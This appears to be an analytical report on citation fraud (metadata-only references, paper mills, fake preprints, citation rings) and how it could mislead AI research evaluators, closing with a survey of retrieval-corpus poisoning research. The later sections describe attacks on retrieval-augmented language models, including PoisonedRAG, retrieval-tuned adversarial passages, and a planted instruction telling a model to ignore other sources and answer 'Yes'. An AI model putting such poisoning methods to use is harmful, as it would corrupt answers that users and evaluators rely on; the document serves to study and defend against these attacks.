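A citation seller doesn't always need to write a paper. When a publisher releases an article, it registers a permanent identifier, called a DOI, with an agency named Crossref and sends a metadata file that lists the title, authors and references. Citation databases use this file and rely on the publisher to fill it in correctly. If an article has 20 references and the file lists 30, ten papers gain a citation that doesn't appear in the article.

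Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaked references*, found that 5,978 of 65,836 references in three journals from one publisher, about 9%, existed only in the articles' metadata, and that most of them benefited two authors. By comparing records from several sources, they showed that the extra references were added when somebody registered the articles' identifiers. Carelessness could explain a few stray references, but it's hard to see how it would favour the same two people thousands of times. A publisher can also replace the metadata file whenever it likes, as Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers and make for fake metrics* (2023) points out, so extra references may be added after publication.

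A follow-up, *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025), covers a much larger case. It compares the reference lists in one journal's PDFs with the lists registered at Crossref and reports 80,205 references that appear only in the registered version. At least 6,059 of these cite a single paper, which had about 1,700 citations in the Dimensions database and 1,800 in OpenAlex. The false references probably outnumber the citations because some files list the paper more than once, which sometimes happens with references of this kind.

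References that exist only in metadata could still mislead an AI evaluator that reads every article in full if, like *Medea*'s agent, it also takes citation counts from an index. In principle, these are the easiest false citations to remove, since anyone who has the PDF can compare its reference list with the metadata, and nobody has to judge whether a reference was relevant. Doing this for the whole literature is much harder because it requires access to the articles, as well as software that can read their reference lists reliably.

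### Reworded papers by invented authors

A network of fake preprints that came to light in 2026 added both text and citations to the literature. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, checked Google Scholar to see who had recently cited her. One citing article was a reworded version of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. None of the fake article's six authors existed, though three had the same affiliations as the real authors. Many of its references were unrelated to its subject.

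The three researchers checked who gained from those references. One name stood out, and Liebel examined a 2025 conference submission by that person, which had 91 citations at the time. Four came from papers published by two established computing organisations, and the rest came from preprint servers. Liebel found that none of the arXiv papers that supposedly cited the submission mentioned it. On SSRN, Liebel found 15 fake papers that did, and soon traced the real papers they were based on by searching for distinctive terms that an LLM would be unlikely to change.

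SSRN had removed 11 of the 15 papers for plagiarism by the time its owner, Elsevier, answered Retraction Watch's questions, and then removed the other four. But nobody has established how far the network extends, since its papers appeared on several servers.

The first fake paper cited two researchers more than any others, and both deny involvement. One suspects an impersonator, and says they noticed the abnormal citations in November 2025, closed their Google Scholar profile and asked for the papers to be removed. The other asked SSRN to take down a fake paper, and told Baltes to ask SSRN which account had submitted it.

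Their denials are plausible, because anyone can create false citations to another person's work. Liebel noted that somebody could automate the process to make a colleague look like a cheat. The review that cited *Cell Transplantation* so heavily had real authors with known ties to that journal. The SSRN fakes list authors who don't exist, so the citations are the only public link between the fakes and the people who gained from them. Those citations can't establish who uploaded the papers, though account records might.

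A reworded copy of a paper, released under different author names, can also mislead an AI evaluator that ignores citation counts. If both versions appear in the evaluator's top five search results, one study can be mistaken for two independent ones.

### Preprint servers and review papers

Some people inflate their own citation counts without inventing authors. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* describes a researcher who uploaded ten short documents in two days to TechRxiv, a preprint server run by the engineering organisation IEEE. In five of them, the researcher was an author of all 37 papers in the reference list. The researcher's citations on Google Scholar rose from around 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024. Their h-index there was 19, or 9 when self-citations and citations from sources with little or no peer review were excluded. A year after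 someone complained, all ten documents were still on the server, and IEEE said it was investigating.

Review papers are well suited to this kind of inflation because they don't need an experiment, an LLM can write one from other papers' abstracts, and it is normal for them to cite hundreds of works. arXiv no longer accepts review papers in computer science unless a journal or conference has already accepted them. Yasir Zaki, who worked on the purchase of the 50 citations, told Retraction Watch that arXiv made this change because authors were using such papers to inflate their citations. In its October 2025 announcement of the rule, arXiv put more emphasis on the large number of submissions that AI had made easy to write.

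The rule should reduce padding in the arXiv papers that ScholarPeer retrieves. It wouldn't stop fake papers presented as original research, like those on SSRN. Computer scientists, who rely heavily on preprints, also now have to wait longer for honest review articles.

### Brokers and cooperative editors

Preprint servers don't use peer review, but most journals do, so a paper mill that sells authorship of journal articles has to get its manuscripts past reviewers. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes paper mills that produce the manuscripts and brokers who place them in journals. Some journals will publish anything for a fee. At others, a few editors appear to cooperate with the authors.

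To find such editors, Richardson and colleagues studied *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor of each article. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. For each of 18,329 editors, the team calculated how many retractions to expect by chance, based on how many articles the editor had accepted each year and the journal's retraction rate for articles from that year. An editor who accepted 100 articles in years with a retraction rate of 0.5% would expect half a retraction, so ten would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Among thousands of editors, a few will have suspiciously many retractions by chance, so the team adjusted its threshold to account for this.

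The team flagged 45 editors who had either accepted unusually many articles that the journal later retracted or that readers criticised on the website PubPeer, or sent their own papers to other flagged editors unusually often. These editors were 0.25% of all editors and had handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. That means about 6% of the articles they handled were retracted, compared with under 0.2% for other editors. More than half of the 45 had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group of editors in four countries sent most of their own submissions to each other.

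Part of this concentration may come from how journals investigate. A journal that suspects an editor will probably check everything that editor accepted and miss similar articles handled by other editors. The retraction notices for the four-country group were nearly identical and referred to "a series of submissions", which fits this kind of investigation. Still, the journal had to find grounds for each retraction, and selective searching can't easily explain why the editors kept choosing one another.

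Brokers are more open about what they do. One, the Academic Research and Development Association, lists on its website the journals in which it guarantees publication. Richardson and colleagues tracked this list over the years through archived copies of the site and compared it with the journals' status in major indexes. They conclude that organisations like this one evade deindexing, the removal of a journal from an index. When a journal is deindexed, a broker can offer clients a different one.

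Sellers also advertise on social media. *Schneider Shorts 1 May 2026* (For Better Science, 2026) quotes a press release about researchers who collected more than 4,000 publication offers from over 200 channels and matched them to published papers. They identified 1,720 such papers in 286 lower-prestige IEEE conference proceedings, with more than 6,500 co-authors from 55 countries. At the worst-affected conference, 23.51% of the papers matched offers. The researchers also found signs of citation manipulation. Because they started from the advertisements, their evidence of a sale doesn't depend on how the papers look.

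The number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature takes 15 years to double, according to daily.dev's *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, a summary of the study by Richardson and colleagues. The estimate includes only papers that specialists have recognised as suspicious, 32,786 in Richardson and colleagues' collection. Papers from mills that get better at avoiding detection would be left out, and a surge of interest in one kind of fake could make the growth look faster than it is.

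### Cancer papers that come with citations

The seller of a fabricated paper can choose its references. "Paper mills have the ability to insert citations into papers that they are selling," says Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist who helped discover the metadata-only references, in an article on NYU's website. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology who also studied reviewers' requests for citations, led a study of how often this happens in cancer research. His team posted it as a preprint in May 2026, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in October.

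The study covers 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. To find likely paper-mill products, Barnett and colleagues used the text classifier from *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, which looks for titles and abstracts that resemble those of retracted paper-mill papers. It flagged 4,085 papers, or 12.3%. 许 (2026) also reported the results in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, a news report for *China Science Daily*. Barnett told the newspaper that people had assumed paper mills published only in journals with low impact factors. *Nature Cancer* was the only journal in his sample without a flagged paper.

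According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years of publication, after which the gap narrowed. The flagged papers mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged papers. Barnett's explanation is that researchers who buy a paper also get a high citation count as part of the deal, because the mill cites its earlier papers in its new ones.

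Adam Day, founder of the research-data company Clear Skies, objected that earlier work had found false positives in the classifier's results. Some of the 4,085 papers may be genuine, and he said it was unclear how much this affected the study. Barnett replied that the flagged papers may well include some real research, but that this wouldn't change the overall trends in such a large sample.

Barnett's reply holds if the errors are random, because random false positives make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose genuine papers average 20 citations and paper-mill papers average 40. If a quarter of the flagged papers are genuine, the flagged group averages 35, so the measured excess would be 75% when the true one is 100%.

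A large sample doesn't help if the classifier tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. It works from titles and abstracts, so it could flag genuine papers from a fashionable speciality where everyone writes to the same formula. Those papers would often cite each other and might gain citations quickly, much like papers from the dozen battery-coating laboratories. Mutual citation among flagged papers is therefore weaker evidence of a scheme than it appears.

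Flagged papers had more citations than the others but fewer readers, and people opened them less often online. A fashionable speciality does not easily explain this mismatch, because it should attract readers as well as citations. A paper mill could produce it by adding references without anyone having read the cited papers.

Many of the extra citations also come early enough to count toward impact factors. Barnett and colleagues calculated a two-year citation rate, similar to an impact factor, for each journal. Flagged papers may have raised the rate for the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* by 10% to 21% a year. 许 reports that 57% of the citations to this journal and to *Molecular Cancer* came from flagged papers. BioMed Central, which publishes both journals, is reviewing the findings and wouldn't comment on whether suspect papers had inflated its impact factors.

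## How false citations change what is retrieved and trusted

An AI evaluator could mistake the extra citations that paper mills supply for a sign of quality. False citations can affect its verdict in four ways. A search tool may rank papers partly by citation count. A research agent may follow reference lists from one paper to the next. A language model may be biased toward work that is already highly cited. A review written in good faith may repeat a false finding, so the evaluator finds it in a source it has good reason to trust.

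### Citation counts in the ranking

Many papers match a typical query about equally well, and search tools often use citations to put them in order. The following formula is illustrative and doesn't come from any particular tool:

score = similarity + w × log10(1 + citations)

Similarity measures how closely the paper matches the query, and w sets how much citations matter. Because of the logarithm, going from 9 citations to 99 adds as much to the score as going from 99 to 999. Suppose a genuine battery paper competes with a false one that matches the query almost as well.

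| Paper | Similarity | Citations | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.80 | 40 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| False, before manipulation | 0.78 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| False, after manipulation | 0.78 | 99 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

With w = 0.1, the false paper overtakes the genuine one at 64 citations, so somebody has to arrange 60 of them. The 50 citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought for their fictional author would leave the false paper just below the genuine one, at 0.95. With w = 0, the false citations have no effect.

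Citations can offset a small difference in similarity much more easily than a large one. If the false paper's similarity were 0.70, it would need about 410 citations to outrank the competing paper. False citations therefore work best when the papers' similarity scores are close, as they often are on a narrow question.

Several real tools use citations this way. According to OpenAlex's help page *Search*, 100 citations raise a paper's relevance score by 25%, and 5,000 raise it by about 50%, the maximum. A paper with 100 citations can therefore outrank an uncited paper whose text score is up to 25% higher. OpenAlex set the limit so that a famous paper that barely matches the query can't outrank a close match. Keenious, another search tool for researchers, also uses citations to reorder publications of similar relevance. According to Ex Libris' *Relevance Ranking*, the company's library search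 service, Summon, combines each record's match to the query with a fixed score that depends partly on its citations. OpenScholar's keyword search relies on citations more heavily than any of these, because it keeps only the most-cited papers.

Some tools now rely less on citations for the final ordering. OpenAlex offers an option in which a model reranks the top 100 results using each paper's title, venue, year and type. Its connectors for Claude and ChatGPT use this option by default. Citations then help decide which papers get into the top 100, but have little influence on their order. If a narrow question has only 80 matching papers, false citations would have almost no effect. OpenAlex also has a search by meaning that returns the 50 most similar works, which is close to the w = 0 case.

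False citations get into the counts that these tools use. OpenAlex takes reference lists from Crossref and similar sources, and can fill gaps with references from the PDFs of open-access papers, but this doesn't remove references that appear only in the metadata. One paper cited by thousands of such references has enough citations in OpenAlex to raise its relevance score by between 25% and 50%. Keenious counts only citations from its own curated index, so it should ignore those from documents it doesn't cover.

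The documentation shows that citations affect ranking, and the fraud cases show that false citations affect citation counts. A direct test would measure a paper's place in an evaluator's search results before and after it received false citations. The Google Scholar experiments came close, but they measured how much the authors' citation metrics rose, not how far the papers moved up the search results.

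### Why a closed ring gains

A plain count treats every citation alike. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, gives more weight to a link from a page that itself ranks highly. Applied to papers, the score of paper p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over the papers q that cite p. L(q) is the number of references in q, N is the number of papers, and d is usually 0.85. A paper's score is the share of time that an imaginary reader would spend on it. At every step, this reader has an 85% chance of following a random reference and a 15% chance of jumping to a random paper.

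Suppose three papers cite only one another, in a circle, and no other paper cites them. The reader can reach them only by a random jump, as with an uncited paper, but then follows the circle until the next jump, which comes after an average of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, steps. Each paper in the circle therefore scores about 6.7 times as much as an uncited paper.

The gain depends on how closed the ring is. If half of each paper's references are to work outside the ring, the score falls to about 1.7 times that of an uncited paper, and if nine tenths are, to about 1.1 times. Genuine papers usually cite a lot of outside work, so a ring that imitated their citation patterns would gain little. The help pages of OpenAlex and Keenious describe ranking by citation counts, not by scores of this kind, so a ring would affect rankings in those tools mainly through the number of citations it adds.

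### Following the references

A citation can also lead a research agent to a paper that its search terms would miss. If an honest author cites a false battery paper because a reviewer demanded it, an agent that starts from the honest paper and checks its references will find the false one, even if no other paper cites it.

Some AI systems combine document search with following citations between papers, as *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) mentions. The study doesn't measure how false citations affect these systems. Researchers who have mapped citations by hand provide the best guide to what such a system would find.

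Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed this belief, connected by 675 citations, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

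Ten of the papers contained the key measurements. Four supported the belief, and all four came from one laboratory. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Authors didn't cite the critical results, even though nobody had refuted them. The laboratory behind the supportive papers didn't cite them either, although it had produced two of the six critical papers itself.

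Review articles made the imbalance worse. Greenberg counted every chain of citations through the network and found that 95% passed through four reviews by the same research group, and 63% through one of them. These reviews contained no new data but directed readers to the supportive papers. The percentages overstate how often an agent would encounter the reviews, because one well-placed citation can belong to thousands of chains. Still, an agent that worked backwards from a recent paper would probably have found the supportive evidence long before the critical evidence.

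Some citations also misstated what the cited paper had found. One of the six critical papers reported no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation of the belief. In another case, authors repeated the suggestion that β amyloid builds up before other damage and came to present it as established fact. Nine of the 37 citations for this idea were to papers that didn't discuss the timing.

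Greenberg then scored the papers' authority with a method that, like PageRank, uses the pattern of links. The ten highest-scoring papers all supported the belief. In a simulation, he changed only the citations, so that authors who cited supportive evidence also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities, although the measurements in the papers were the same.

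The distortions didn't require bought citations or invented papers, and Greenberg leaves open whether they were deliberate. He chose a single belief in his own field, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

Similar patterns have turned up elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of studies on surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. Authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that publications on the plastics chemical bisphenol A were 1.5 times as likely to be cited if they reported harm as those that did not, a much weaker bias than Greenberg found.

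Following references to the end can also expose an unfounded claim. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced the citations behind two figures, for irrigation's share of the world's food production and water use. The network for the water figure alone had 2,926 documents. It looked for chains that ended in a document that gave no source or didn't contain the claim. An agent could run the same check, but it would have to open every document in the chain rather than stop at the first respectable review.

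### Models that prefer famous papers

Even without a search tool, a language model tends to recommend papers that are already highly cited. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers that appeared after GPT-4's training cutoff and asked the model to suggest replacements from memory. About 64% of the suggested references existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

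In a larger study, the same group (Algaba, Holst and colleagues) gave GPT-4o details of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked for as many references as each paper had. The model produced almost 275,000 references, and the team could match about 117,000 of them to real publications. Around 90% of the matched references were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the human authors' references.

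Part of this may come from memory rather than preference. Famous papers appear many times in training data, so a model can recall their titles more accurately. These studies could count citations only for titles that exist. An evaluator with a search tool doesn't have to remember a title to find a paper.

The preference also depends on whether the sentence endorses a claim or disagrees with it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed single sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. The models chose papers 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those the human authors chose. The difference was largest in sentences that endorsed a claim and much smaller in sentences that disagreed with one, where two models chose less-cited papers than the humans did.

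The models also criticised or contrasted less often, in 11% to 17% of their citations compared with 19% for human authors. Where a human had been critical, the models wrote an endorsement between 12.5% and 31.1% of the time. They hadn't seen the original sentence, so this doesn't mean they misread a criticism. But a model that fills gaps with endorsements could add to the kind of one-sided record that Greenberg described. Live web search left GPT-5.1's tone essentially unchanged.

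*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an evaluator's situation by testing how models choose among papers they are given. The researchers showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic, and let them cite at most ten from each set. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the author names, shuffled the years, and hid the venues and citation counts.

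The 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the models' citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had picked at random. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic largely favoured the same papers, so an evaluator that combined several companies' models would keep much of the bias. The best mixture still had 55% of the excess concentration. Eight experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable shared preference, but one of them completed 41 of the 53 sets, so the human comparison is less informative.

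The models in this test couldn't see which papers were famous, so their choices depended on something in the titles and abstracts. They may have learned from past citations what highly cited papers sound like, or they may have judged the content in similar ways. Either way, someone who wanted every model to choose a false paper might have more success tailoring its abstract than buying citations for it.

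A model's memory probably adds little to the effect of new false citations. Citations bought last month aren't in the training data of a model already in use, and 60 of them wouldn't make a paper one of the most famous in its field. The preference for established work may even protect the evaluator from an unknown false paper, though it would be more useful to a cartel whose papers became well known years ago. None of these experiments showed a model the same paper with different citation counts, so they don't establish whether a bought count directly sways its judgment.

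### Honest reviews that repeat a false finding

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a stated method and combines their results. Doctors give such reviews great weight, and an AI evaluator has good reason to do the same. If a review includes a fabricated study, readers who would never have trusted the study itself may accept its finding from the review.

In *Citation Contamination of Systematic Review Literature in the Life Sciences*, Tang and Cai (2024) compared the references of 100,000 systematic reviews published between 2013 and 2023 with a list of 7,887 papers that journals had retracted because of paper-mill involvement. They found that 179 of the reviews, about one in 560, cited at least one of these papers. The number of such reviews rose from four in 2016 to 58 in 2023.

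The count includes only papers that journals had already retracted. Richardson and colleagues' collection of suspected paper-mill products is about four times as large, so the true number of affected reviews could be considerably higher. Of the 246 citations that Tang and Cai found, 61 were made after the cited paper had been retracted, when checking the reference list would have revealed the problem. Publication in a good journal offered little protection, since 23 of the 30 reviews that cited two or more paper-mill products appeared in journals in the top half of their field by impact factor.

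Tang and Cai counted citations and did not recalculate the reviews' results, so they can't tell how many conclusions were wrong. One false study among fifty might not change a review's conclusion. But one review cited 13 paper-mill products, all in its results section. Another, on endometrial cancer, cited at least five. The US government later cited that review in a rule that added uterine cancer to the conditions covered by the World Trade Center Health Program. The rule may well have had enough other support, but an evaluator that found both the review and the rule could count them as two separate pieces of evidence.

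Documents that people trust also cite suspect work. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers connected to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a scheme for selling authorship rather than a real group of scientists. At least one author of each paper listed the network as an affiliation. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. *Beyond Retractions* (2026) adds that members of the network cited one another and acknowledged a fake funder.

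A paper with purchased authorship can still contain real data, so some of the guidelines may rest on sound results. A citation in a patent is weaker evidence of harm than one in a guideline. A patent may cite a paper only to show that an invention differs from earlier work, while a guideline that cites a paper in support of a treatment can affect what patients receive.

This route is difficult to close because once a review has restated the false finding, the review will still contain it even if an index deletes the false paper. OpenScholar checks that a retrieved passage supports each statement, but the review's sentence would pass that check.

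Checking the review's sentence against its source would help if the review had misreported the source, which is a common mistake. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, cite an earlier estimate that 25.4% of quotations in the medical literature contain an error and 11.9% contain a major one. They tested eight language models on 1,453 citations and found they struggled most with errors that can't be detected without understanding the source, such as turning a narrow result into a general claim. But even a perfect checker would pass a review that accurately reported a fabricated result, so the evaluator has to look into the original study to catch the fabrication.

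### Where citation fraud and corpus poisoning differ

Researchers have documented citation fraud for decades, but this record is only partly useful for predicting what corpus poisoning will look like.

| | Citation fraud | Corpus poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Links between papers | The text that a system reads |
| Usual aim | Credit for an author or journal | Belief in a particular claim |
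| Documents needed | Many to raise one paper's count | Possibly a few, if they match the query |
| Cost | From very little to thousands of dollars | Little on the open web, more in a selective index |
| Who is responsible | Often a named author, editor or journal | Often someone anonymous |

Changing citations alone can't add a false sentence to the literature, but it can distort a verdict by moving true but one-sided papers into the top five and pushing others out. The papers Greenberg studied had a similar effect by leaving out critical results. A planted document needs no citations to be retrieved if the search tool ranks by similarity. Paper mills combine the two methods by producing both false text and false citations, and their products are the closest thing in the scholarly record to planted documents.

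Buying citations and poisoning a corpus differ more in their aims than in their methods. A researcher who buys citations wants a higher count and may not care whether anyone reads the papers. One mill's customers may work on cancer, soil and computer networks, so their papers needn't support a common conclusion. Someone who poisons a corpus needs the evaluator to read the documents and reach a chosen conclusion. Figures on the spread of paper mills therefore don't measure how often anyone has tried to control the answer to a specific question. The two aims can coincide, for instance if a company that sells a battery coating pays for papers that praise it.

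The number of documents needed depends on the manipulator's goal. One document normally adds only one to a given paper's citation count, so the false battery paper's 60 extra citations would take 60 documents, or 60 altered metadata files. The same documents can raise the citation counts of many papers at once, as the six fake papers from Granada did. Filling three of the evaluator's top five places takes only three documents, provided they rank high enough. Experiments with planted documents have measured how few are needed.

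The costs of padding references and planting false claims overlap too much to distinguish the two. In *Organized Scientific Fraud Is Growing at Alarming Rate*, Reese Richardson says that paper mills often charge hundreds or even thousands of dollars for a place in an author list. An upload to ResearchGate or a web page costs almost nothing, whether it contains padded references or a false claim. A paper in a selective journal costs more for either purpose, because it has to get past an editor. An evaluator that accepts only leading venues raises the price of both kinds of manipulation, though mill papers in high-impact cancer journals suggest that some customers will pay it.

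Scholarly publishing usually leaves more evidence of who was involved than the open web does. Journals know who submitted a paper and who handled it, and they can retract it or dismiss an editor. On the open web, a poisoner can publish under a false name without even revealing who benefits. *Beyond Retractions* points out that critics of scholarly publishing have concentrated on publishers, while very little has been written about the responsibilities of universities and funders.

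## Planted documents in a retrieval corpus

A false battery paper can affect a verdict only if the search returns it and its claim outweighs whatever else the language model reads. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for systems in which a language model answers from documents that a search tool has found.

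### Two conditions

The retrieval condition depends on the competition. If a system passes the top k documents to the model, a single planted document p gets in when

sim(q, p) > s_k

Here sim(q, p) is the similarity between the query and the planted document, and s_k is the similarity of the k-th best genuine document. Suppose the five best genuine battery papers score between 0.82 and 0.74. A planted paper that scores 0.76 pushes out the fifth, but one that scores 0.70 has no effect.

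A planted document meets the generation condition if the model gives the chosen false answer when it reads only that document. Zou and colleagues expected a document that passes this test to do well alongside other documents too.

Researchers tested this attack on three collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts from Wikipedia and the web. For each collection, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question, each about 30 words long. The planted texts were written without access to the corpus, the search tool or the model answering the questions. The system read the top five search results for each question. With PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, it gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections.

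Texts that met only one condition did much worse. These are the results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia:

| Planted text | Share of planted texts returned | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the question | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless strings tuned for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| Text tuned only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| A plain false paragraph | 48% | 69% |
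| PoisonedRAG, built for both conditions | 96% | 97% |

Of these, the plain false paragraph is the closest to a fake paper. The search returned nearly half of the copies because they were about the right subject, even though nobody had adjusted them for the search tool. On one of the other two collections, it returned 99% of the copies, and the system gave the false answer to 100% of the questions. On the other, it returned 36% of the copies, and the system gave the false answer to 57% of the questions.

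The meaningless strings come from an earlier attack by Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023). In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, they tuned passages so that their embeddings were close to those of many questions at once. Fifty passages tuned on the Natural Questions dataset reached the top 20 results for more than 94% of questions put to a collection of financial documents and another of online forum posts, and for 76.1% of questions put to a collection of scientific papers.

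Those numbers are for one especially vulnerable embedding model. With other models, it took up to 500 passages for the search to return one for half of the questions, and passages tuned for one family of models never worked on another. Zhong and colleagues measured only what the search returned. When Zou and colleagues reran the attack, it changed almost none of the answers, because the passages contained nothing for a model to repeat.

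### When true documents compete

In the main PoisonedRAG test, nearly all of the five retrieved texts were planted, so the 97% success rate was measured on a model with almost nothing true to read. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) likewise states that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

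Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much this matters. They ran 13 attacks on standard question sets, then added more texts containing the correct answers and ran the attacks again. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, it fell from 81% to 20%. (The starting figure of 62% is lower than Zou and colleagues' 97%. The two teams graded answers differently, which may explain part of the gap.)

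The added texts displaced some of the planted ones from the retrieved results, lowering the planted texts' retrieval score on Natural Questions from 0.96 to 0.48. They also seem to have outweighed the planted texts that were still retrieved. In Zou and colleagues' earlier test, plain false paragraphs had the same retrieval score but produced 69% false answers, compared with 11% when the texts were added. The comparison is rough because the models and grading differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that the other texts retrieved in the earlier test were often only loosely related and didn't state the correct answer.

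Adding true documents gives only partial protection. It reduced the success rate of one attack, designed to work with a single planted text, from 88% to 50% on Natural Questions.

Many real systems also rerank their results, as OpenScholar does. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested older attacks with and without a reranker that its developers had trained only on ordinary documents. The figures below are success rates on 500 questions from Natural Questions, with a small Llama 3 model writing the answers.

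| Planted text | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction telling the model what to answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| The most successful single-text attack | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| A plain false paragraph | 37.0% | 27.6% |

Many planted texts rank highly because they contain the question. The reranking set-up removed this advantage by attaching the question to every candidate document, genuine or planted. A plain false paragraph relied little on this advantage, and with the reranker it was almost as effective as PoisonedRAG. Ordinary false prose may therefore be nearly as worrying as the elaborate attacks for a literature search that reranks. The same paper also constructs texts that do get past rerankers, so the low figures in the table apply only to attacks that had not been adapted to reranking.

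### Malicious text that no search returned

Much of the research on planted text gives the text directly to the model, without testing whether a search would find it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this on 11 standard collections, including medical papers, financial questions and scientific claims, with 100 natural queries for each. For each query, they planted one text and checked whether it reached the top five results. Without tuning, the planted text never reached the top five in any collection.

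This result need not conflict with those for plain false paragraphs, because the texts were very different. Chang and colleagues planted an all-purpose instruction to ignore other sources and answer "Yes". It was unrelated to the query topics, such as reimbursement or heart disease, so almost any genuine document was a better match. Their finding is good evidence that off-topic malicious text ranks too low to be retrieved unless somebody optimizes it to rank higher, but it is not much evidence about a false paper on the subject of the query.

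After Chang and colleagues added a short tuned prefix, often of ten words or fewer, the same instruction reached the top five results for nearly every query on most of the collections. The tuning cost about $0.21 per query with OpenAI's embedding model. An attacker needs a good guess about which embedding model the target uses, since a prefix tuned for one often failed on another. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search, without keyword search or a reranker, so systems that combine methods may be harder to manipulate.

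They also found that queries were harder to attack when the fifth-best genuine document had a higher similarity score. They call this score, the s_k of the earlier formula, corpus competition. It averaged about 0.64 on a nutrition and medicine collection, where every attack succeeded. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 where the attack failed. The size of the collection didn't matter; one with 5.4 million documents was as vulnerable as one with 36,000.

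A large index doesn't protect an evaluator by itself. An index of 100 million papers may hold only two that address a narrow question. If the evaluator retrieves the top five results, the other three are weak matches that a planted document can easily outrank.

Chang and colleagues also ran PoisonedRAG's method with a single planted text. It succeeded 58% of the time on Natural Questions with a Llama 2 model. Zou and colleagues had reached 97% with the same model and five texts. Other details of the set-ups may differ, but the gap is about what would be expected if several agreeing documents influence the model more than one does.

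### Search methods and duplicate databases

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested how a system's design affects the success of poisoning. They planted a false passage for each question and ran all 432 combinations of two question sets, three search methods, three search depths, three arrangements of databases, four ways of cutting documents into pieces, and two language models. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each choice changed the rate of false answers.

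| Change | Effect on false answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Embedding search instead of keyword search | −7.3 |
| Graph-based search instead of keyword search | −14.3 |
| Adding a second, clean database | −4.4 |
| Planting the passages in both databases instead of one | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 |

Pereira and colleagues found keyword search the most exposed method, while Zhong and colleagues had no success at all against the same keyword formula, BM25. The difference can be explained by what each team planted. Zhong and colleagues wanted a few passages to match thousands of different questions, and no short passage can contain the words of them all. Pereira and colleagues wrote a separate passage for each question and made it share the question's wording, which raises a passage's rank in keyword search. Someone who wants to change one verdict can likewise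 tailor a passage to a single question.

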